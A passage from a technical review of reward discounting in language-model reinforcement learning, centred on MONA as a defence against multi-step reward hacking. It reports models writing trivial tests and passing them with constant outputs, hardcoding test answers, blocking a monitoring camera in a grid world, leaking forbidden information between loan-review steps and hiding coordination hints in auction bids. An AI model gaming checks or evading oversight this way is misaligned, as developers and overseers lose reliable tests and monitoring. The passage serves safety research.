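A direct test would be to train the same turn-level critic twice, with the same rewards, λ and limit on updates. One run would discount each turn by a constant γ. The other would discount a turn of m tokens by c^m, with c chosen so that a turn of average length had the same discount in both runs. For example, if turns averaged 200 tokens and γ were 0.95, c would be about 0.99974. A turn of 1,000 tokens would then reduce later rewards by 5% in the first run and by about 23% in the second. Comparing the trained models would show whether discounting by tokens within a turn makes them act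 sooner, reason less or fail more often on tasks that need long reasoning.

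## Experiments with a discount of zero

At γ = 0, training gives each action credit only for its immediate reward, which researchers call *myopic optimization*. In the experiments so far, developers looked for the discount that made a model best at its task. Safety researchers want to shorten the horizon because a model that gets credit for distant rewards can learn a long strategy for exploiting a flawed reward. Cutting off that credit removes the incentive to learn such strategies, but also the incentive for useful preparation. Baronio and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave each draft of a GPU kernel only its own score.

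Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to keep some foresight. It trains the model on each step's own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

### Foresight from an overseer

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it depends on at least two steps that only work together. For example, writing a weak test and then passing it takes two steps, whereas flattering a user in one reply takes only one.

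Ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected return, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, whereas MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rₜ + approvalₜ

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but must give the estimate without seeing what the action led to. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as replacing foresight from optimization with foresight from the reward. For example, the overseer approves a model's clarifying question because it expects the answer to help, whether or not the answer does help in that attempt.

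The training system splits each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs the usual policy-gradient update. The split matters because the exact gradient of the return from the prompt at γ = 0 would train only the first step (see the example from Nota and Thomas above).

Setting λ to 0 in GAE is not enough to make training myopic. Like MONA's target, the resulting one-step estimate adds a prediction about the future to the current reward. But GAE's prediction comes from a critic that learns from the outcomes of earlier attempts, including successful hacks, so the estimate can give credit to a step that sets up a hack.

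Myopic training can produce a good long-term policy if the approval is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected return of the best policy from the next state onwards, the policy that maximizes MONA's objective is also the best policy for the full task. If the approval is instead an expert's expected return from that state, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state, because it picks the best current action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, although both proofs assume perfect optimization.

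### What each agent has an incentive to control

An agent has a *control incentive* over something in its environment if it could get a higher score by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this is true when a path runs from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward that the objective counts. Farquhar and colleagues prove the following for a single action in a longer episode:

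| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| States | The state the action produces and all later states | Only the state the action produces |
| Rewards | The current reward and all later rewards | The current reward and approval |

In the proof, the paths under ordinary training run from the action through each later state to the reward in that state. MONA's objective leaves out those later rewards, so these paths don't connect the action to anything being optimized.

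The approval itself appears in the second column, so the agent still gains from making a bad action look good to the overseer, but it gains nothing from setting up a later deception. The theorem describes the objective for one decision at a time and doesn't establish how a trained network will behave. The same weights make every decision in an episode, so what a model learns at one step can carry over to another.

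### Writing tests and then passing them

In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step programming problems. In the first step, the model reads a problem and writes ten tests for a solution. In the second, it writes a program and earns a reward for passing its own tests. This imitates work where developers rely partly on the model to define success.

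A separate, frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests from 0 to 1. It checks whether the inputs are valid and the expected outputs are correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The program's reward is the fraction of tests passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the program's reward.

Both methods used these rewards, but ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's reward. Suppose two sets of tests are equally correct, and the model's programs pass 80% of the harder set and all of the easier set. With γ = 1 and no length penalty, the harder tests have a return of 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 under ordinary training, and the easier ones 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Under MONA, both have a return of 0.1, so it neither favours nor penalizes easy tests.

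The length penalty added to the incentive to pass tests without solving the real problem. It typically reduced the reward by between 0.2 and 1.0, as much as failing two to all ten of the tests. The model therefore benefited from tests that a very short program could pass, even when it could have solved the real problem.

Gemini already did well on problems like these, which left little for reinforcement learning to improve. The researchers therefore told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this may have affected what the model tried during training.

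Both models improved over the first 300 to 400 updates, but the one with ordinary training was already writing narrower tests. In one problem, the task was to capitalize the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

By about 500 updates, the ordinary model was clearly hacking. On a list-sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, on an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. A correct program would also have passed, but it was eight characters longer, which would have lowered the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the model usually repeated one trivial test and returned a constant. On a problem about removing repeated elements, it tested only that an empty list gives an empty list, then wrote a program that always returns an empty list.

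Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and plotted the scores over about 1,500 updates, but did not list final values. Ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the measured score, which uses the model's own tests, but lower on the true score, which uses separate high-quality tests. Models trained with either method tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

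The experiment is good evidence that credit from the second step caused the hack, because nothing else differed. It is weaker evidence that the overseer's approval taught the model to write good tests. The judge ignored coverage, and more varied tests are more likely to contain mistakes, so the test score gave the model no reason to write more varied tests. The MONA model's broader tests probably came from habits it had before this training.

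Agents trained on full episodes don't always discover a profitable long-term strategy either. In an experiment in an appendix by Farquhar and colleagues, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each could outbid the other in half of them, so both would have earned more by taking turns winning at a very low price. They sometimes tried to coordinate, even hiding hints in their bids, but ended up bidding to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that the strategy was too hard to learn with two agents learning at once over long episodes.

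### A camera that the agent can block

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences in Camera Dropbox, a simulated 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but an agent can earn more by first blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

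At γ = 1, this hack always has the higher return if the agent can finish it in time, since two boxes yield at least 1.5 after the step penalty and one box yields less than 1. A moderate discount could remove the incentive. Suppose the intended plan scores after 6 steps, while the hack scores after 12 and again after 18. Ignoring the step penalty, the hack has the higher return only if γ¹² + γ¹⁸ exceeds γ⁶, which requires γ above about 0.923. Ruling out a quicker hack would require a lower γ, which would also make slow but useful plans less attractive.

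The MONA paper used a hard cut-off instead of a discount. Rewards for the next M steps counted in full, and approval replaced all later rewards. Setting M = 1 gives MONA, and M = 50 covers the whole episode. The approval came from the expected return of a policy that does the task as intended.

With a cut-off of M = 1, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With longer cut-offs, it learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random noise to the approval. The agent needed a larger M to perform well as the noise increased. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate values of M gave good performance without hacking.

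Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer cut-off to learn the task. At M = 1, however, the agent hacked less with no approval than with very noisy approval, perhaps because random errors in the approval sometimes favoured the moves that block the camera. In this environment, myopia therefore prevents most of the hacking, while most of the agent's ability to do the task comes from approval.

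The safe range of M depends on the length of the shortest hack, which developers of a real system wouldn't know. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without hacking. A shorter cut-off is also not always safer or less effective. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the route that looks better over two steps ends in a large loss.

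Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the same task with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data they released. Ordinary PPO with γ = 1 hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as when it started from scratch, so MONA does more than prevent an agent from discovering the hack.

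### When approval depends on outcomes

The safety of MONA depends on where the approval comes from. If the overseer waits until the end of the episode and uses the actual future return as approval, then rₜ + approvalₜ is the undiscounted return, and training is identical to ordinary training at γ = 1 even though it nominally uses a discount of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several options between this extreme and pure prediction. An overseer who asks how they would finish the task themselves approves only steps they could build on, which is very safe but restrictive. The researchers usually prefer to have the overseer predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues. A prediction market could judge more complicated plans, but its traders might notice that a step sets up a hack and bet on a high reward without telling the overseer. Running the agent's plan in an accurate simulator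 gives up most of the benefit.

The MONA experiments also tested one form of outcome-based approval in a two-step loan review, where ordinary training had taught the model to pass forbidden information from the first step to the second and MONA had not. In this version, a frozen model completed the second step, and its result served as the approval for the first. The hack returned because the trained model learned to write first steps that nudged the frozen model towards the forbidden decision. Myopic optimization had removed the trained model's incentive to cooperate with its own later step, but the approval still rewarded it for cooperating with the frozen model.

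Heath tested approval from classifiers, simple models that estimate how likely an action is to lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best run never hacked but did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Training these classifiers also requires examples labelled as hacking, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize a hack.

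### Exploits and strategies outside MONA's reach

Some reward hacks take only a single step. In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote a long series of "if" statements that returned the expected answer for each test. This wasn't the best strategy, because the length penalty lowered the reward for such programs, but MONA itself doesn't discourage it.

Training on one reply at a time, which is equivalent to γ = 0 between turns, is also vulnerable to single-step hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares this method with training on whole conversations. With both methods, the reward model's score kept rising while results on MindEval, a separate evaluation, improved and then declined. Models trained with either method relied on some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once.

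Developers can make single-step hacks easier to catch by choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but smaller steps require more judgements. Yang and colleagues point out that accurate step-level rewards take expertise and careful annotation, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they give a model fewer things to exploit.

An alternative to a zero discount keeps later rewards but changes how they combine. With a model that scores each step of a solution, training can use the lowest remaining score instead of the sum. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding another step worth 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 2.9 but leaves the minimum at 0.2, so padding a solution with easy steps doesn't increase the reward. This substantially reduced hacking of step-level rewards, although a hack in which every step scores well would still be rewarded.

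MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring of reward hacking first.

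A discount of zero removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but doesn't guarantee that they will disappear. Each step of a hack might still look best to the overseer. A model might also choose a step that commits its later self to a plan, even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues consider this second possibility a reasonable concern because a model's goals can differ from its reward. Whether training produces goals that outlast an episode is a separate question.

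### Selection can restore a longer horizon

An older experiment shows that γ = 0 in the learning algorithm doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour when something outside the algorithm selects for long-term results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round was:

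| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1, so cooperation gives the higher return only if γ is above 0.5. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time and average −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperated would average 0.

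With REINFORCE at γ = 0, the learners defected as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still used γ = 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate raised its own rewards in later rounds, so it scored well and population-based training copied it. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

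Part of this effect comes from the longer period over which the outer process compares learners. A different outer algorithm, which maximized total reward over a given number of rounds, produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every round, likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so tends to have a higher current reward.

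The same correlation can keep γ = 0 from producing myopic behavior even without outer selection. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Both cooperative moves and defections mostly followed moves of the same kind, so the estimates mixed the effect of the current move with that of the previous one. This could make the two actions look about equally good.

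These learners were tiny, and the REINFORCE policy had a single parameter. If language model developers train several models with MONA and keep the ones that do best on complete tasks, the development process as a whole selects for the outcomes that MONA kept out of each update. The effect would probably be smaller than in these experiments, because choosing once among a few models is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best learners in a large population.

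Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moved learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner received the benefit of each cooperative move. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, although cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training predicted users' clicks better but also changed their interests faster and further.

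Later work addresses both the selection effect and the wider problem of systems that change their own inputs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats such changes as one of two main challenges in keeping a system aligned when its circumstances shift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal test for whether an objective rewards influencing people. The objective does so if every optimal policy makes those people's preferences develop differently than they would under a policy of doing nothing. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways AI systems could become far-sighted, including an outer learning loop and imitation of far-sighted people.

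## Theory: how the pretrained model and the discounted reward combine

A language model can learn to plan ahead in pretraining and keep that ability in reinforcement learning, whatever the discount. Reinforcement learning then makes some of its plans more likely and others less likely. With a KL penalty, a short formula gives the optimal distribution over plans, and γ affects that distribution only through the return.

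### Foresight from next-token prediction

In pretraining, each token has its own loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Later tokens don't affect this loss, so pretraining can look like training with γ = 0.

People wrote the tokens that a pretrained model learns to predict, often with a plan in mind. A novelist may plant a clue in chapter 2 for a murder solved in chapter 20, and a programmer may start a project by writing tests that become useful weeks later. If 10% of programmers in some situation start with tests, a perfect predictor gives that opening a probability of 10%, although it never receives a reward for a finished project. To predict such text well, a model needs some representation of where the writer is heading. Its foresight comes from the writers, much as foresight in MONA comes from an overseer.

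The token losses also add up to a loss on the whole text, because log-probabilities add up across tokens. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, used this identity to prove that next-token training has the same optimum as training a model that scores complete sequences. At that optimum, the score of token y after text s has two parts:

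q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

The first part measures how well the token fits locally. The second, V, combines the scores of everything that could follow it. Together they have the same form as the recursion for the return, with γ = 1. But V reflects what people tend to write next, not how well things turn out for them.

A real model may fall well short of this optimum because it must estimate V from the preceding text alone, whereas an exact calculation would cover every possible continuation. Blondel and colleagues bound the resulting divergence between the two distributions by 2T times the largest error in any token's score, where T is the maximum length. If T is 1,000 tokens and the largest error is 0.001, the bound is 2. Their experiments confirmed the theory only on tiny models with small vocabularies.

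Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. In their test, the path-star task, the model sees several paths leading out from one central point and must give the path to a given target. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because every later point has a single successor. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that next-token models struggle with this task because they learn local shortcuts. Blondel and colleagues reply that the difficulty is in reaching the optimum, not in the objective. If they are right, a model that reached the optimum would look ahead, but training does not always produce such a model.

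Next-token training can also lead a network to prepare for later tokens. Later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones, so the loss on a later token helps train those earlier computations. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this pre-caching. When they blocked it, small models could not learn a task that required storing which tokens followed the letter "A" for use much later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little pre-caching in GPT-2 and more in larger models.

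### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability of response y before reinforcement learning, and let G(y) be its discounted return from the prompt. With a KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) G(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average return. The second is the KL divergence from the original model, which is zero only if the two models give every response the same probability. To find the best policy, define

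π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(G(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

G(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z

Substituting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Since β log Z does not depend on π, the best policy is π*, where the divergence is zero. Each response's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(return/β).

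The objective comes from control theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets its solution for language models, π*, as a Bayesian posterior, where the original model is the prior and the exponential of the reward is the likelihood. If rewards are never positive and β = 1, exp(reward) can be treated as the probability that a response is acceptable. A response with a reward of −2 then has about a 14% probability of being acceptable, and Bayes' rule reduces its weight accordingly.

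Korbak and colleagues used this to explain why the penalty matters. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward is perfect and training explores every possibility. They did not discuss discounting, but the derivation works for any score of a complete response, including a discounted return.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the result to complete agent attempts. An agent cannot change how likely a tool is to give a particular reply, so reweighting whole attempts is exact only when replies are predictable. Otherwise, an expected value for each action must replace the return in the exponent. Blondel and colleagues give this step-by-step version for any γ, discounting later penalties as well as later rewards. The two versions agree if the model makes one choice at the start and everything after it is predictable, as in the following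 example.

### A short-sighted plan and a far-sighted one

Suppose the pretrained model follows a short-sighted plan 90% of the time and a far-sighted one 10% of the time. The first earns 0.4 at once, and the second earns 1 after ten turns. Dividing one plan's new probability by the other's removes Z:

new odds of the far-sighted plan = (0.1 / 0.9) · exp[(γ¹⁰ − 0.4) / β]

With β = 0.2 and γ = 1, the exponential is e³, or about 20. The odds in favour of the far-sighted plan rise from 1:9 to about 2.2:1, a probability of 69%. The table gives this probability for other settings.

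| Penalty strength β | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 11% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 23% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 86% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a strong penalty, the discount has little effect. At β = 2, a model trained only on immediate reward would still choose the far-sighted plan 8.3% of the time, close to its original 10%. With a very weak penalty, the best policy nearly always follows the plan with the higher return, which is the far-sighted plan if γ is above 0.4^(1/10), or about 0.912.

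At β = 0.2, both the pretrained model and the discounted reward affect which plan the trained model chooses. Training makes the far-sighted plan more likely than before when γ is above 0.912, but it becomes the more likely of the two plans only when γ is above about 0.983. Between these values, the far-sighted plan has the higher discounted reward, but the trained model still usually follows the other plan. At γ = 0.95, for example, the effective horizon is 20 turns, twice the length of the far-sighted plan, yet the model chooses that plan only 23% of the time. Someone watching this model could wrongly conclude that its objective ignored rewards ten turns away.

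### When pretraining or reward dominates

The strength of the penalty matters only relative to differences in return. Multiplying every reward by ten and keeping β at 2 would give the same result as using the original rewards with β = 0.2.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. At 0.3, the model found a correct solution within eight attempts on 82.5% of problems in the PantryPlan task, slightly more than with a method that rehearsed stored solutions instead of using the penalty. On another task, MathIR, it solved 20.7% of problems with the penalty and 81.6% with rehearsal. The same β can therefore be harmless on one task and prevent most of the learning on another.

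Several recent recipes for training agents set β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then doesn't include the original model. The original model still matters as the starting point, because training can reinforce only what the model samples.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed this case by treating a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Without a penalty, training raises or lowers the score behind each policy's weight at a rate of

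(current probability) × (its return − the average return)

With unlimited training, all the probability moves to the policies with the highest return. The starting model and the discount both affect how long this takes. In the two-plan example, the far-sighted plan takes three times as long to reach 50% at γ = 0.95 as at γ = 1, because its lead in return is a third as large. Compared with starting at 10%, it would take about eight times as long starting at 1% and about 76 times as long starting at 0.1%.

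Early in training, a model can even learn a common plan faster than a better but rarer one. Suppose 90% of attempts fail and earn nothing, 9% follow the short-sighted plan and 1% follow the far-sighted one. At γ = 1, the short-sighted plan's score at first grows more than three times as fast because the model samples that plan more often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this with a model that can either solve tasks honestly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat, which always works. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to solve tasks honestly, but longer training moves it to cheating.

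More training can also weaken the influence of the original model when β is above zero. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one, as Ayoub and colleagues did. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k complete rounds have the same optimum as one round with β/k. At γ = 1 and β = 2, ten rounds would therefore raise the probability of the far-sighted plan from 10% to 69%, compared with 13% after one round.

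The reward does not distinguish between two plans with the same return. For example, a coding agent may earn the same reward for code that will be easy to maintain next year as for code that will not. With a KL penalty, the formula keeps the original ratio between these two kinds of code. Without one, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two policies are equally good, the one that starts out more common keeps becoming more common relative to the other. Pretraining therefore has the most influence over consequences that the return leaves out, including everything after the episode.

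### Plans that training never samples

In the formula, a plan with an original probability of zero stays at zero, however much reward it would earn. Language models rarely assign a response zero probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a long sequence can be extremely small.

Suppose the pretrained model follows the far-sighted plan with probability one in a million, and let γ = 1 and β = 0.02. The formula multiplies the plan's odds by e³⁰, about 10 trillion, so it predicts that the best policy will follow the plan almost every time. But if training draws 100,000 attempts, the plan has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once. If it never appears, training has no high return to reinforce. Raising γ to 1 cannot help with this, but an example of the plan in the model's earlier training could.

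Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion for any trait of a model's responses. If s(y) measures how strongly response y shows the trait, then one update changes the average by

change in trait = covariance of s(y) and π_new(y)/π_old(y)

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If no response shows the trait, s is zero for every response, so the covariance is zero too. If some responses show it, the trait can spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in responses that training makes more likely. A habit of planning ahead could therefore spread through training on short tasks, or even at γ = 0, if responses with plans happen to earn more immediate reward.

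### Where the formula fails

Real training does not compute π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO often optimize substitutes for the objective behind the formula. For example, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can make a small difference in score count as much as a large one. If developers discounted the score of each whole attempt, γ = 0.95 and γ = 1 would push equally hard towards the far-sighted plan in the example, and the balance between reward and penalty would no longer match the stated β.

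Developers also stop training long before it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a chosen KL divergence as an implicit penalty that often gives results similar to an explicit one, but says the exact Bayesian result probably does not hold in that case. Two runs can stop at the same divergence with different mixtures of plans, depending on which plans each run happened to sample early.

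The formula also treats every prompt separately, so it predicts that training on one set of prompts will leave responses to all others unchanged. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some can change its responses to others. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model with 1 billion parameters to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to 0%, because the model had learned to answer as Alice everywhere.

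The effect of a discount can spread in the same way, as it seems to have done in the models of Ma and colleagues. Transfer can also help a far-sighted style that is rare at first. The forum post *Physics of RL* models competition between a general way of reasoning and skills specific to each task. Its example is reasoning about how to obtain reward, but the equations apply to any general pattern. A rare pattern can outcompete the specific skills if it earns more reward than they do at the start, transfers well between tasks and is reinforced on enough different tasks. The rarer it is, the more tasks it needs. The equations take the rates of transfer between tasks as inputs, and nobody has yet measured these rates for planning in a large training run.

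## Measurements of how far ahead language models plan

In theory, a trained model's foresight can come from pretraining, the reward it was trained on, or both. Researchers have looked for it in models' choices between sooner and later rewards, in their internal activity, and in their behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. Only the before-and-after comparisons give direct evidence of what reinforcement learning changed.

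### Choosing between sooner and later money

Economists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, varying the amounts and delays. They fit a curve to these choices that gives the present value of a delayed reward r. An exponential curve divides r by 1+δ for each year of delay, where δ is the yearly discount rate, so the yearly discount factor is 1/(1+δ). A hyperbolic curve, which economists usually use for people, gives r/(1+kd) for a delay d.

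Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, gave such a test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. The sooner reward was always 1,000 tokens of an imaginary currency, payable in a month. The later one came 1 to 36 months after that and included interest of 5% to 200% a year. In each language, they gave GPT-3.5 each of the 63 choices 100 times and GPT-4 each choice 10 times.

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, but the interest rate didn't affect its choices, so no standard discount curve could describe them. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but chose the later reward only 16% of the time. Its estimated discount rate was roughly 170% to 220% a year, compared with less than 100% in the human studies that Goli and Singh cite. When they asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, and its estimated discount rate fell to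 120% to 150%.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, using 217 settings with 100 samples each. Before fitting a hyperbolic curve, they checked that a model's choices favored some money over none and placed less value on money the later it came. Only three models passed both checks, and all three discounted more steeply than people do.

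Later studies found less consistent results. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models lists of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which choice they would switch to the later reward. The discount factor calculated from the switching point could range only from 0.62 to 0.95. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to covering this whole range when told to be either present-oriented or future-oriented. The other ten did not, and GPT-4o became slightly less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers were so scattered that the researchers compared the model to a random number generator.

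Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' choices look like discounting at all. They offered sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days, then fitted the probability of choosing the later reward:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

Here d is the delay, r is the premium (the extra money as a fraction of the sooner amount), and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Anyone who discounts needs a larger premium for a longer wait. At a discount factor of 0.999 per day, for example, the premium should be at least 3% for 30 days and about 20% for 180 days.

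Most of the models did not follow this pattern, though Qwen3-8B clearly did. In the fit for Qwen3-4B, longer delays required less compensation. Arithmetic was probably not the problem, because Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly by expected value when its reasoning mode was on.

Some models look more patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test and found discount rates (k) below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 now to the models and about $72 to a person. The studies used different models, amounts and delays, so they don't show that language models have become more patient over time.

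### Why a discount rate for money is not γ

A discount factor of 0.95 from a questionnaire measures something different from a training discount of 0.95. In training, how much a reward is discounted depends on the number of steps between the action and the reward. A question about money takes one turn to answer, whichever option the model picks. If a scorer then grades the answer, the grade arrives after the same number of turns for "$20 today" as for "$25 in a month", so γ discounts both grades equally. A model trained on such questions at γ = 0.5 per turn would have no more reason to take the $20 than one trained at γ = 1.

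The model also doesn't receive the $25, so the money is not its reward. Its choice may reflect what people have written about money, or what it has learned a helpful assistant should recommend.

The measured discount rates also change when γ can't have changed. With the same weights, GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% of the time in Russian. Grok-3-mini went from impatient to patient because of one sentence in its prompt. A hyperbolic curve also has no single discount factor. With k = 0.1 per month, one more month of waiting lowers a reward's value by 9% at the start but by 4% after a year.

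Strong discounting in training could still affect these answers by making a model favour quick results in general. None of these studies varied the training discount, so they could not detect such an effect.

### A representation of short and long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for the parts that control its preference between short-term and long-term options. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers used three main techniques:

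- They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations whether a text favoured the short or the long term.
- They used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the choice.
- They copied activations from a prompt with one time horizon into a prompt with another and checked whether the choice changed. This is called activation patching, and it tests for cause and effect.

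The experiments used 1,000 pairs of simple prompts and 4,588 more detailed prompts with explicit time horizons. All the techniques pointed to layers 17 to 35, in the second half of the network. Probes were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%). In these layers, time horizons formed clusters ordered from seconds to centuries. Where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, this graded representation became a preference for one option or the other.

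The researchers then tried to change the preference by adding a "long-term" direction to the model's activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. In open-ended writing, the model's advice shifted from dealing with emergencies to strategy. Stronger interventions damaged the quality of the text. The same intervention had much less effect at layer 26, where probes worked best, so probe accuracy isn't necessarily a good guide to which layer to intervene on.

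This is good evidence that the model has an internal concept of short and long term that influences its choices, but weak evidence about planning, because the model used the concept badly. In a separate test of 960 prompts, it chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first in the prompt. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

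The study also does not establish where the concept came from. Pretraining could have produced it, since people often write about the short and long term. To separate the effects of pretraining and later training, researchers would need to take the same measurements on the model before and after each stage.

### Choosing a word before reaching it

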